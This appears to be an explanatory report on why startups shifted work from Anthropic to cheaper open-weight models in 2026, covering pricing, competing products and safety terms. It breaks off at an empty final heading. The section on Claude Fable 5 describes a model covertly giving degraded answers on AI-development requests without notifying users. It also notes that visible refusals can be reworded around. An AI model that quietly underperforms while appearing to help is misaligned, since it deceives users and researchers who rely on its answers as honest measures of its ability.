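# Startups and researchers moving from Anthropic to cheaper open-weight models in 2026

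## What the Wall Street Journal reported in July 2026

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco that develops the Claude models and sells access to them. Many of its customers are software companies that build products on Claude. During 2026 some of those customers moved part of their work to cheaper models, many of them Chinese, though most of them kept Claude for the rest. The move drew wide attention in the last week of July, when the Wall Street Journal published *A Backlash Against Anthropic Is Brewing in Silicon Valley* (2026), which the Hindustan Times reprinted on 29 July. The original came out on 27 or 28 July, since it discusses a letter that Anthropic's chief executive published on the 27th, and a detailed Chinese summary, 凤凰网科技's *抢伙伴业务、倡导封闭AI生态，硅谷掀起反Anthropic风潮* (2026), went online on the night of the 28th, New York time.

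Startup founders, software executives and AI researchers told the Journal that they had begun turning to cheaper models after seeing Anthropic release tools that competed with other companies' products. A company might also switch simply because Claude costs too much or because the alternatives have become good enough, and two other Journal reports from the same summer are mostly about those reasons.

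### What Anthropic sells, and what the alternatives are

Anthropic sells Claude through an API, which lets customers' software send requests to the model, and charges them for what they use. It also sells subscriptions, which give a person a capped amount of use for a fixed fee. Its own applications include the Claude chat app, the programming tool Claude Code and, since April 2026, the design tool Claude Design. These applications can compete with the products of software companies that buy API access.

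The API charges by the token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes. One token is about three quarters of a word, according to O'Brien's *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as a corporate fad* (2026), so a million tokens are roughly 750,000 words. Bills grow quickly when companies use agents, programs that work through a task in many steps. An agent may call the model ten or twenty times for one task and resend the accumulated text each time, as State of AI's *Tokens Got 75% Cheaper. Companies Blew Their AI Budgets Anyway* (2026) explains.

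Claude is a closed model. It runs only on services that Anthropic operates or licenses, and Anthropic sets the price and can change or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds. Others can then run the model on their own computers and modify it, within the terms of its licence. Companies that don't want to run the hardware can rent the model from a hosting firm. Several firms can host the same model, so they compete on price. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* notes that such a model is hard for anyone to control after its release. News reports often call these models "open-source", although many of their developers keep the training data private.

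Chinese companies make most of the open-weight models in the Journal's reports. DeepSeek makes V4, Moonshot AI makes Kimi, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) makes GLM, and the e-commerce group Alibaba makes Qwen. American makers include the chip company Nvidia, which makes Nemotron, and Meta, which released Llama. In June, researchers still put the best closed models four to six months ahead of open rivals on complex tasks, according to 智东西's *OpenAI、Anthropic急了？* (2026), a Chinese account of the Journal's reporting that month. A lead of that size may not matter much for sorting email or drafting a reply.

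### The three complaints

The oldest of the complaints concerns Claude Design, which some in the industry saw as a direct challenge to Figma, a design-software company and Anthropic partner. Some founders and startup executives called the launch a wake-up call. They said it led them to conclude that Anthropic might compete for their customers too, and that only then did they look seriously at cheaper open-weight models, especially those from outside the American frontier labs (the developers of the most capable models). Figma's chief executive, Dylan Field, said at an industry event that Anthropic had not been "consistently candid" in its communications. Upstarts Media, a publication about startups, had reported the remark three days after Anthropic announced Claude Design. Sarah Sachs, who leads AI engineering at the note-taking company Notion and attended the event, told the Journal that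 some companies "might have been overly trusting." The English wording of her quote comes from *Silicon Valley Turns on Anthropic as Safety Rhetoric Clashes With Commercial Ambition*, published by the trade site Techstrong.

In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of its powerful Mythos model with added safety limits. At first the model gave weaker answers to some questions about AI development without notifying users, and researchers called this anticompetitive. Anthropic also kept Fable 5 data for 30 days and did not offer zero data retention, a contract term under which a provider stores none of a customer's requests. Customers with sensitive data objected. Others feared that Anthropic would train new models on their material and use those models to compete with them, a fear they also connected with Claude Design.

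The third complaint is political. Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies signed a letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models. OpenAI and Google later backed it, and the number of signers passed 70. Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that a developer cannot revoke or update weights after releasing them. That position made Anthropic the "clearest public skeptic" of the most capable open models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Critics, including some government officials, told the Journal that the warnings served to hold back competitors that threatened Anthropic's revenue. Vishal Misra, a vice dean at Columbia University's engineering school, said public fear gave the company "leverage to get regulations done in their favor". Kevin Bryan, who studies innovation at the University of Toronto, defended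 Anthropic, saying that users strip the safeguards from an open model as soon as it is out and that worries about this are "real and widely shared".

### How Anthropic replied

Anthropic's spokesperson told the Journal that the measures were necessary to keep the models safe and to stop adversaries from using them to create serious risks. The company had already apologised for the hidden limits on Fable 5 and made them visible, though it still refused requests that its systems flagged as risky. The spokesperson also said that employees could not view the retained conversations, that Anthropic had promised not to train new models on them, and that the retention rule covered only Fable and Mythos. Amodei answered the third complaint in the letter of 27 July. He wrote that Anthropic had "never advocated" a ban on open-weight models, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support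 open-weight AI ban* (2026) also reports, and that open models without dangerous capabilities were a public good.

These replies deal with safety, privacy and policy. 凤凰网科技 reports no reply to the complaint about competing products, which founders gave as their reason for looking elsewhere. A promise not to train on customers' data addresses part of that concern, but Anthropic could still enter a customer's market by other means.

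### The Journal's two reports on price

The Journal had described a similar movement on 11 June, seven weeks before the backlash article, but with hardly any mention of grievances. *The AI price war is here, piling pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic* (Olson and Li, 2026) reported that companies "chafing" at rising costs were adopting routing tools, which send each task to the cheapest model judged able to do it and save Claude or ChatGPT for the harder ones. Executives who used these tools said the tools cut the cost of some work by as much as 95%. That figure is the users' own best case, so it is weak evidence of what a typical company saves. Dan Robinson, founder of the bug-finding startup Detail, had shifted 90% of its workload from Claude and Google's Gemini to custom models and GLM.

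The same report described Lindy, a startup that sells an AI assistant. Its founder, Flo Crivello, had begun testing DeepSeek's V4 about two months earlier. Crivello found it comparable to Claude Sonnet, one of Anthropic's mid-priced models, on inbox management, calendars, email drafts and meeting transcription, at about a tenth of the cost. Crivello put the saving at millions of dollars. Lindy later moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek, which Crivello told CNBC was "a matter of survival for the business", according to State of AI. Crivello's stated reasons were about cost, so Lindy is a fairly clear example of a company switching because of price.

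Anthropic responded in June that businesses increasingly judge a model by the price of a finished task. A stronger model may need fewer tokens to complete a job, which would partly offset its higher price per token. The company also noted that it sells cheaper models.

The other price report, *Corporate America Has Suddenly Decided to Stop Blowing Money on AI*, was out by 26 July, at most a few days before the backlash article. The report, by Angel Au-Yeung, Katherine Bindley and Tina Li, described a turn from "tokenmaxxing", the spring trend of using as much AI as possible, to "thrift-maxxing", the search for the cheapest model that can do the job. In many cases companies were adding cheaper models alongside those of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the opening reproduced in OODA Loop's *Corporate America Has Suddenly Decided to Stop Blowing Money on AI*. The legal AI startup Harvey, for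 example, trained GLM-5.2 further for its own purposes and let it call Fable 5 when a task looks hard.

Telnyx, which builds infrastructure for AI agents, is harder to classify because its move involved both price and trust. The Next Web's *A million words costs $50 from Anthropic and 87 cents from DeepSeek* reports that the company ran 1,000 agents on a top Anthropic model under a subscription of $200 per employee. Anthropic then stopped allowing outside software of the kind Telnyx used on its subscriptions. David Casem, the chief executive, said paying by use instead would cost about $100,000 a day. Telnyx rebuilt its system so that Z.ai's models run its agents, which now number 1,400, while Fable plans the work and an OpenAI model reviews it. Telnyx acted because of the cost, which Anthropic's rule change had created.

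### What kind of evidence the backlash article offers

The backlash article relies on interviews with named and unnamed people. It doesn't give the number of cancelled contracts or the amount of spending that left Anthropic. The named critics show that the resentment was real and reached senior people, but they are weaker evidence that it led customers to take their business elsewhere. Field complained as the head of a company whose market Anthropic had entered, Misra is an academic, and Mark Suman, chief executive of the startup Maple, objected to Anthropic's stand against distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). For the switching itself, both 凤凰网科技 and a short English summary, Shopifreaks' *Anthropic faces a Silicon Valley backlash* (2026), cite unnamed founders and executives.

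Sachs is the named source closest to an actual purchasing decision, and her reasons were mixed. In the conference talk *Notion's Token Town*, Sachs (2026) warned against relying on a single provider, but she also argued that an AI product cannot depend on favourable token prices. Notion uses cheaper or open-weight models for simple jobs such as email triage and reserves frontier models for complex jobs such as deep research, according to Conffab's *Token Town (why compute strategy is product strategy)*. Even a company that trusted Anthropic completely could reasonably divide its work this way.

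Some numbers supported the June report. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, DeepSeek's share of AI use rose from under 1% in April to 17% in May. OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives access to many models, found that its high-spending customers' use of open models grew four times as fast as their use of closed ones between autumn 2025 and spring 2026. Neither figure shows why anyone moved, but much of the period OpenRouter measured came before Claude Design, the product the founders blame, so the shift was already under way by then.

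The founders could still be right about their own reasons. Someone who had ignored cheap models for a year may well have tried one because of Claude Design. But in April 2026 Anthropic also moved enterprise customers to usage-based billing, and Lindy was starting its tests of V4 at about the same time. Interviews held in July cannot easily separate these possible reasons, particularly when the person interviewed is by then angry with the supplier.

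### The order of events, April to November 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Design in April. By late May companies were complaining openly about cost, and Microsoft had cancelled most of its Claude Code licences partly for that reason, according to Axios' *AI sticker shock hits corporate America* (2026). Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June but took it offline on 12 June for nearly three weeks, after a dispute with the White House over a security flaw led to export controls. Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 the day after the shutdown and cited the shutdown as proof that customers could not rely on American models, according to The Next Web. Developers who had built on Fable 5 told Palazzolo, in *Why Open-Source Models Are Benefitting From The White House Clampdown*, that the withdrawal had burned them, which gave them a reason to leave that had little to do with price or Anthropic's motives. Moonshot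 announced Kimi K3, which came close to the American frontier, on 16 July. Anthropic released the cheaper Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, and the Journal's backlash article followed within days. By mid-August OpenAI had cut the price of its cheapest model by 80%, and Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) described both companies as fighting to keep cost-conscious customers. Anthropic's prospectus for a stock-market listing was public by 27 October, when Mowshowitz (2026) linked to it in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The company went public on 19 November, the day of a protest outside its offices that AFP covered in *'We don’t want to die': protesters slam Claude creator Anthropic after IPO* (2026).

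## How Anthropic came to compete with companies that buy its models

A developer that sells a general-purpose model cannot know in advance what people will use it for. Application companies find out by buying access to the model through the API and building products around it for programmers, lawyers or designers. They buy more tokens as their products catch on, so the developer can see which customers are growing and build an application for the same kind of work. The developer also starts with a cost advantage, because it pays only what it costs to run the model, while the application company pays list price for every token.

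Anthropic's accounts give a rough upper limit on that cost. In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue was 1.72 times its spending on computing and infrastructure, according to Sacra's company profile, *Anthropic*. That spending was therefore about 58 cents per dollar of revenue, and some of it went to things other than answering customers' requests. So on average across everything it sells, Anthropic can run Claude for its own applications for less than about 58% of what outsiders pay.

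Anthropic's pricing for businesses adds to the pressure on companies that build on its models. Its self-service enterprise plan starts at $20 a month per user, plus usage at API rates. A software company that builds on Claude also pays for usage, and must charge its customers more than that to pay its own engineers and sales staff and make a profit. Anthropic has engineers and sales staff to pay too, but it can cover those costs with what it charges for tokens.

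Supermarkets do something similar when they put own-brand cereal next to the brands whose sales taught them what customers buy. The Decoder's *The AI industry's platform trap* compares the AI companies with Microsoft, which sold both an operating system and programs that competed with other companies' programs on it.

### Claude Code and the coding tools

Anthropic launched Claude Code in February 2025. A programmer gives it a task such as fixing a bug, and it reads the project's files, edits them, runs tests and hands back the changes for review. Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, already sold programmers similar help and offered Claude among its models, so the launch made Anthropic both a supplier to Cursor and a competitor for its users.

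Claude Code was generating about $2.5 billion by early 2026, up from $500 million the previous September, according to *The Money Machine* in the newsletter genaipod. The newsletter also puts Anthropic's share of the AI coding market at more than half and OpenAI's at about 21%. These figures don't come from Anthropic's accounts, so they are best treated as rough estimates.

Cursor has since built its own model, Composer 2.5, on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. According to Sacra, this gives a coding company more control over the model's cost and behavior, and keeps the customer relationship inside the company's own product. Price and competition are hard to separate as motives, because Cursor already had good reason to want cheaper tokens but needed them more once its supplier was selling a competing tool.

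### The February add-ons and the fall in software shares

Anthropic was full of programmers, so programmers were a natural first market. At the start of February 2026 it expanded into other fields with plugins for Claude Cowork, an application that gives office workers the kind of agent Claude Code gives developers. Each plugin adapts Claude to one line of work. The legal plugin, for companies' in-house lawyers, could review contracts.

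Shares in RELX, which owns the legal database LexisNexis, had their steepest one-day fall since 1988 as alarmed investors sold, and Thomson Reuters and Wolters Kluwer dropped as well, according to Pajkovic (2026) in *Why Lawyers are Switching to Claude AI*, a guide published by the contract-review startup Spellbook. The selling went on for days and spread to financial data and real estate companies, according to TBPN Digest's *Anthropic upended the software market this week* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal's coverage. Salesforce and Intuit fell again on the Thursday, when Anthropic released a stronger model. Above the Law (2026) reported that the investment bank Jefferies called the episode the "SaaSpocalypse", after software as a service (SaaS).

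The plugin worried people because some legal products seemed to add little to the model underneath. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sends Legal Tech Market Warning With New AI Tool* (2026) described the launch as a warning to any vendor whose product is little more than a "wrapper" for someone else's model, since its customers might now go straight to Anthropic or OpenAI to save money. The Beverly Hills Bar Association told its members that Harvey, Legora, Spellbook and dozens of smaller firms build on models such as Claude and GPT, add legal workflows and clause libraries, and charge a premium.

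The share price falls reflect investors' fears and do not show whether the companies have lost customers. Startups that sell legal products built on Claude were not publicly traded, so investors sold shares in publishers such as RELX and Thomson Reuters, even though these publishers own large collections of legal material that Anthropic does not have.

Some of those companies soon moved closer to Anthropic. By the end of March, Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis had announced deep integrations with Claude, which they described as partnerships, according to Legal Geek's *AI game plans*. Both had already been working with OpenAI's models. Thomson Reuters also rebuilt CoCounsel, its legal assistant, on Anthropic's software kit for making agents while testing its own model, Thomson, the Law Gazette reported. That model could reduce its reliance on Anthropic. CoCounsel also competed with Claude's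 plugins, though Thomson Reuters' product chief was by then arguing in public that they were different kinds of product. Wong (2026) noted in *Legal AI is splitting in two* that the announcement of CoCounsel's millionth user came within hours of Anthropic's launch of further plugins for legal, finance and HR work.

### Claude Design and Figma

Anthropic released Claude Design on Friday 17 April. It turns a prompt, an image, a document or a company's existing code into prototypes, slide decks and screen mockups. Anthropic released it as a research preview for paying subscribers and kept it off by default for enterprise accounts. Figma's shares still fell about 7% that day, from roughly $20.32 to $18.84, while Adobe's fell 1 or 2%, according to Mentat's *A side product, a 7% drop*.

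Two months earlier, Figma's chief executive, Dylan Field, had sounded relaxed about Anthropic. When Heath (2026), in *Figma's answer to the AI software sell-off*, asked him whether Figma's new integration with Claude Code reflected a formal commercial partnership, Field called it "pretty much purely organic". The closest tie between the companies may have been Mike Krieger, a co-founder of Instagram and until recently Anthropic's chief product officer. He sat on Figma's board and co-led the Anthropic team that developed Claude Design.

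Krieger formally resigned from the board three days before the launch, according to *How A Board Departure And Product Launch Sparked An Anthropic And Figma Feud* (Konrad, 2026). On the Monday after the launch, another Figma director, Andrew Reed, asked Field about Anthropic in front of an audience at an AI event. Field said Krieger had been "awesome on the board", then made the "consistently candid" remark about Anthropic. Many in the room would have recognized the phrase, which OpenAI's board used when it dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023.

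Field's complaint was thus more about notice than about the product. Board members learn a company's plans, and three days is a short gap between leaving the board and launching an apparent rival. *Does Anthropic want to eat your business?* (Rieger, 2026) reports that Figma was "blindsided". Konrad's sources also explained why Anthropic had not expected a quarrel. Its surprise is easier to believe if people there really thought of Claude Design as the small experiment it was presented as.

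Canva, another design company, was moving towards AI at almost the same time as Anthropic moved into design. Its chief operating officer, Cliff Obrecht, told users that Canva was changing from a design platform with AI tools to "an AI platform with design tools", according to eWeek's *Anthropic Drops 'Figma-Killer' as Canva Goes All-In on AI*. The dispute unsettled companies in other markets because Figma was a partner of Anthropic, and partners had the most reason to feel they had been "overly trusting", as Sachs of Notion put it.

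### Claude for Legal and the case of Spellbook

On 12 May, Anthropic released a much larger set of legal tools. Fortune (2026) reported that it included more than 20 integrations with software that law firms already use and 12 plugins for particular jobs, from checking a company before a merger to drafting an employment handbook. Claude could now also work across Word, Outlook, Excel and PowerPoint and carry information between them. The underlying model had scored 90.9% on BigLaw Bench, a test of legal work devised by Harvey, an Anthropic customer.

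Spellbook had the most direct reason to worry, since its product reviews contracts inside Word. The investment firm Activant Capital (2026) noted that Anthropic included Claude for Legal in its existing plans at no extra charge. By November, Pajkovic had written in Spellbook's own guide that a Claude seat costs a fraction of an enterprise legal AI seat and that Claude can edit Word documents with tracked changes. Pajkovic also listed what Claude lacks, such as market data to compare a contract against.

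According to Sacra, Forbes reported that same month that Spellbook had moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Claude for Legal entered its market. OpenAI's leading models are closed, like Claude. A company that wanted only the cheapest tokens would more likely have chosen an open-weight model such as DeepSeek or GLM, so the move to OpenAI looks at first like distrust of Anthropic.

That reading calls for caution because Spellbook was never very likely to choose an open-weight model. It had tried further training of a model early on, given up, and put its effort into the software around other companies' models, according to Anthropic's customer case study *Spellbook runs 530,000 contract reviews a month with Claude*, which was online by late August. Spellbook could still have rented an open-weight model without modifying it, but then it would not have used the main advantage of having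 the weights, which is being able to modify the model.

The case study also fits poorly with the distrust theory because Spellbook was still letting Anthropic advertise it as a happy customer more than three months after Claude arrived in Word. Spellbook was running mostly Claude models, its engineers worked in Claude Code, and it used Claude Fable 5 to set the standard for grading other models. Anthropic published the page to sell Claude, so the page's positive tone is weak evidence, but Spellbook's people did agree to be quoted. One of them, the senior engineer Jordan Weir, said that Anthropic had often been well ahead of everyone else, "so I pushed a lot of features into the Anthropic bucket," and an engineer who assigns work this way will reassign it when another company is ahead.

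OpenAI was trying hard to win these customers. In September, its *Introducing Astra for Law* (2026) announced a version of the new GPT-6 Astra model with settings and tools for legal work, which law firms and legal software companies could build on. OpenAI may also have been cheaper. The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* reports that Anthropic took a hard line on discounts once customers had used up the tokens they had bought, and that OpenAI saw an opportunity and was more flexible. Price can therefore also explain a move between two closed providers.

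If Spellbook moved from Anthropic to OpenAI, it would still have a supplier that competes with legal startups. In its announcement of Astra for Law, OpenAI names Harvey and Legora as companies that can build on it, but also courts law firms directly.

Scott Stevenson, Spellbook's chief executive, said that Anthropic's arrival was good for business. In *Scott Stevenson, CEO of Spellbook, on building Cursor for contracts*, Stevenson told Asplund that Spellbook was booking about 200 demonstrations a week with lawyers in December and about 450 after the headlines about Claude's legal tools. Stevenson attributed most of the increase to that publicity, and called tools like Claude "gateway drugs for lawyers", who try them and then want something more specialised. Stevenson thought Harvey and Legora had more to fear because their products are closer to a chat box. Chief executives have an incentive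 to say this in public, and the interview seems to predate the larger May release.

Distrust probably played some part in Spellbook's decision, given the order of events Forbes reported. There isn't enough evidence to show that it mattered more than a better offer or a better model from OpenAI.

### Claude Tag and Slack

By the end of June Anthropic was competing with a much bigger customer, Salesforce, which owns the workplace messaging service Slack. Anthropic's Claude Tag is an AI assistant that works in Slack group chats. It remembers what people have discussed, flags unanswered threads, and handles coding, analytics and file searches. Salesforce already sold a similar product, Slackbot, which runs on Anthropic's technology. Salesforce promoted Claude Tag on social media anyway, which confused some of its own employees, The Information reported.

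Salesforce is in a stronger position than Figma was. It promoted the new product at launch, so at least part of the company knew about it in advance. It owns the service that Claude Tag runs on, which gives Anthropic a reason to stay on good terms. It also holds a stake in Anthropic that Sacra values at about $5 billion, so it would recover a little of whatever Slackbot lost. A startup that is only a customer of Anthropic has none of these protections.

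### The ban on outside agents under flat-price subscriptions

In early April, two weeks before Claude Design, Anthropic changed what its subscriptions cover. Many people had been using their flat-fee Claude subscriptions to power outside agent software such as OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. Palazzolo reported in *Anthropic's Compute Crunch Strikes Again* that Anthropic told these users they would have to buy extra capacity to keep using Claude this way.

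Palazzolo links the rule to a shortage of computing power. Anthropic's run-rate revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) had just passed $30 billion, 58% more than at the end of February, and the company needed enough machines to serve the new demand. A flat fee is profitable as long as most customers use the service lightly, but a customer whose agent works through the night uses far more computing power.

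Anthropic's top individual plan costs $200 a month. At the autumn list prices that Sacra gives for Fable 5.1, $200 buys either 20 million input tokens or 4 million output tokens. An agent that resends its accumulated text at every step can use that up quickly, although Anthropic charges less for text it has already stored. Telnyx faced this difference between subscription and per-token pricing when it lost the use of its subscriptions.

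The shortage explains why Anthropic wanted to limit heavy use. It doesn't fully explain why the limit depended on whose software was doing the work, since Claude Code also runs agents and stayed on the subscriptions. The reason may have been technical, because Anthropic can tune Claude Code to use its machines efficiently but can't do the same for third-party programs. Either way, a developer who wanted to run an agent on Claude for a flat price now had to use Anthropic's own software. The rule made the cost advantage of owning the model visible on customers' bills.

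### The charge that Anthropic learns from its customers

Some critics go further and say that Anthropic learns how its customers' businesses work from the data they send it. This claim drew the most attention in early July, after Anthropic announced an AI model for science, named the drug companies Sanofi and Novo Nordisk among its clients, and said it would soon start developing drugs itself. Alex Karp, chief executive of the software company Palantir, said on CNBC that businesses should ask whether they were giving up their data as well as paying for tokens. The investor David Sacks agreed on the All-In podcast, and another investor, Chamath Palihapitiya, has repeatedly warned customers of OpenAI and Anthropic that "you are letting the fox into the henhouse". Rieger, who reported these remarks, added that all three men have interests in Anthropic's competitors.

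None of the three offered evidence that Anthropic had used a customer's data to build a product. Anthropic's standard commercial terms bar it from training models on what business customers send through the API, and the company also gave assurances about the data it kept under the 30-day rule for Fable 5. Outsiders cannot check these promises, which is part of why zero data retention matters so much to companies with secrets. Spellbook applies zero data retention across its whole product.

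Anthropic can learn a good deal about its customers without reading the text they send. It counts tokens to bill them, so it knows which customers are growing, how fast, and which models they use. If a dozen contract-review companies double their spending in a year, Anthropic can tell from the invoices alone that lawyers will pay for contract review.

Customers also voluntarily share a lot of information with their suppliers. Anthropic's case study of Spellbook, published with Spellbook's permission, describes roughly 15 arrangements of agents for reviewing a contract and identifies which models handle the harder parts. Spellbook measures how often lawyers accept each suggestion, and it reviews the same contract ten times to see whether the same problems turn up. Anyone planning a rival product would find this information useful.

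The products are poor evidence that Anthropic spied on its customers. Spellbook has sold AI contract review since 2022 and Figma is a listed company, so nobody needed private data to see that law and design were worth entering. Drug development is a more serious case, because a drug company's questions to a model could reveal which compounds it is working on. Sanofi's lawyers can reasonably worry about this, but the risk is far from proof that Anthropic used the information.

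### The case for ordinary competition

Many people in the industry see nothing sinister in a supplier entering its customers' markets. Monasterio (2026), in *After Anthropic, AI's low-calorie growth is over*, argues that AI companies with no real edge should expect to lose. On this view, the customers who feel betrayed already had weak businesses, and Anthropic just happened to expose them. Activant Capital doubts that model developers will capture most of the profit in law. It thinks models are becoming infrastructure, and that infrastructure owners rarely earn as much as the specialists who build on it.

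The specialists' results up to the autumn fit this better than they fit February's predictions. The Information reported that revenue rose at Rogo and Hebbia, which sell AI tools to financial firms, despite the looming threat from Claude's finance tools. LawFuel's *Harvey Gets Harvey Specter. Legora Gets a Judge and a Law* (2026) put the combined valuations of legal AI companies at about $20 billion by October, though its full headline adds that the AI labs "get the rent". Rising valuations are compatible with an unhealthy dependence on a supplier, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that Anthropic had already taken these companies' customers.

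Anthropic also committed an initial $100 million in 2026 to training, technical support and joint marketing for its partners, and has a $200 million partnership with the data company Snowflake, according to Sacra. Deloitte has made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees. Consulting firms like Deloitte have less to fear from Claude Design or Claude for Legal than a startup with one product does, and they can sell other developers' models alongside Claude.

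A model developer has less power over its customers when they can switch to another supplier. In a June report by The Information, summarised by The Decoder, Quinn Slack, a co-founder of the coding-tools company Sourcegraph, raised the possibility of a single winner. If one developer pulled far ahead of the rest, application companies would have to accept its prices and restrictions even while it competed with them. In 2026 they had alternatives. Companies often used both OpenAI and Anthropic and shifted work between them as new releases changed which model was best at a task, according to Sacra. For simpler work, they could also rent an open-weight model. The risk is greatest for products that need the strongest model, because a rival model even a few months behind may not be good enough.

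## The restrictions Anthropic justified on safety grounds

A company whose product needs the strongest model has to accept the developer's terms. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026, it added hidden limits on help with AI development and ended zero data retention. In July, it did not sign the industry's letter defending open-weight models. Anthropic gave safety reasons for all three decisions, but critics suspected a business motive each time.

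### Hidden limits on help with AI development

Safety limits distinguish Fable 5 from Mythos 5, which only vetted partners can use. These limits rely on classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests for risky subjects. If a classifier detects hacking, biology, chemistry or an attempt at distillation, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead of Fable 5, and the user sees a notice.

Anthropic at first treated a fourth subject, the development of frontier language models, differently. On page 13 of the system card, a 319-page document of safety tests and disclosures, it said Fable would still answer such requests, but less effectively, and that "these safeguards will not be visible to the user". The card no longer includes this passage, but Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, quoted it on release day in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*.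 The limits covered the software for the first and largest stage of training, the systems that spread training over many machines, and the design of AI chips. Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to Goldman's *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026).

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explained that the company worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems without equally good safeguards, though it was uncertain how severe this risk was. Anthropic's terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to build competing models, but a contractual ban does little to stop people willing to break it.

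The secrecy bothered researchers more than the ban did. Suppose a university group tests whether Fable can write the code for a large training run, and the code is bad. Fable may be poor at the task, or Anthropic may have weakened it for that request. Repeating the test doesn't help much, because the same request will probably trigger the same limit. So the group can't publish the score as a measure of Fable's ability. Visible refusals cause much less trouble, since testers can count them and report them separately.

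The 0.03% estimate would not have reassured these researchers, because much of that traffic was likely to come from people like them. Classifiers also make mistakes. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that Fable's biology classifier downgraded the question "What is protein?" That mistake was visible to the user, but a researcher whose harmless question set off the hidden limit would just have received a worse answer and had nothing to report to Anthropic.

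Lambert wrote that a model which becomes less intelligent without notifying its user is "categorically misaligned". He asked why Anthropic had not used a visible classifier, as it had for biology. Some critics would normally side with Anthropic, including safety specialists and Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led its effort to build an AI scientist. Neyshabur complained that the model would become "a bit dumb" when Alzheimer's research reached the AI part.

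Anthropic backed down late on Wednesday, the day after the release. A spokesperson apologised and said, "We made the wrong tradeoff." The new arrangement was much like the one Lambert had asked for. In Anthropic's own apps, Opus now answers flagged requests, and the user sees which model replied. On the API, Anthropic blocks these requests by default and returns a reason. This is a real improvement for companies that build on Claude, because their software can recognise the refusal and retry with another model, such as an open-weight one.

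The restriction remained after the secrecy ended. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) welcomed the end of the secrecy but thought Anthropic should have dropped the whole category of refusals. In August the company loosened a different filter, and its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests. As of December, *Covered Models*, Anthropic's page of rules for its most capable models, says that safety classifiers still check all traffic to those models, including Fable 5.2, released in November. The page does not list the subjects the classifiers look for.

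### The reasons for the limits

Anthropic gave more reasons as the week went on. A spokesperson said in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) that the company would keep downgrading some requests, partly because of the ban on building competing systems, which it called standard in the industry. The spokesperson also cited national security. America and its allies lead in advanced chips and in the software that gets the most out of them, and Anthropic did not want foreign adversaries to use Claude to catch up.

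That last reason is narrower than the rule, which applies to a university in Ohio as much as to a Chinese chip designer. Anthropic could answer that it often can't tell who is behind an account. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, raised an objection that is harder to answer. He argued that if faster AI development is the danger, the lab with the best model should stop using it for frontier research and give everyone else access. Anthropic instead kept using its model for that research and restricted others' access.

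Anthropic's worry about developers with weaker safeguards answers Howard's argument only for people who already believe that Anthropic is more careful than its rivals, which outsiders can't easily check. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, wrote that the "secret sabotage" supported the theory that AI safety is hype that labs use to justify monopolistic behaviour.

Anthropic openly acknowledged the commercial side, labelling the limits "competitive use safeguards" in a heading of its system card. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thought the motives were probably part competition and part safety, and that Anthropic was entitled to both. He called only the secrecy a serious mistake.

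Secrecy may have made the restrictions harder to get around. Someone who sees a refusal can reword the request until it gets through, while someone who receives a mediocre answer may give up. But the method works by misleading users, who can't tell whether Anthropic has used it on them.

### The end of zero data retention

The second new term, 30-day retention, changed nothing for most customers, because Anthropic already kept ordinary API requests for up to 30 days and stored consumer conversations. The rule affected organisations that had negotiated zero data retention, many of them in regulated industries such as banking and healthcare. From 9 June they had to turn retention on wherever they wanted to use Fable or Mythos. The research firm Forrester warned in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* that using these models voided a zero-retention agreement for that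 traffic, and that customers could not opt out. They could keep zero retention only on other Claude models, such as Opus.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that requests are retained because some misuse can't be detected from any single request. An attacker may send hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping one will work. A spying campaign may spread its work over many requests that each look harmless. To detect either, a safety system has to compare recent requests, so they have to be stored for a while.

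This is a sensible argument for keeping the data, but it doesn't show that Anthropic itself must keep it. Who kept the data mattered a great deal to companies that feared Anthropic as a competitor. Under the rule, retained data already stayed in Amazon's or Google's systems when customers used Claude through those companies' main AI platforms.

Anthropic's spokesperson told the Journal that employees could not view the retained conversations. Under the written policy, nobody at Anthropic can read them by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can when an automated system flags possible harm. Each access is recorded in a log that the reviewers cannot alter. Anthropic can also keep flagged material longer than the 30 days. According to *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, the company may keep requests and answers that break its usage policy for up to two years, and the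 scores its classifiers gave them for up to seven.

Anthropic promises not to train on business customers' data without explicit permission, according to *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Forrester reports a broader promise, that Anthropic would use the retained data only for safety. Neither promise completely removes the worry about confidentiality, because a person at the supplier may still read a conversation about an unannounced product if a classifier wrongly flags it.

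### Microsoft's response and the September change

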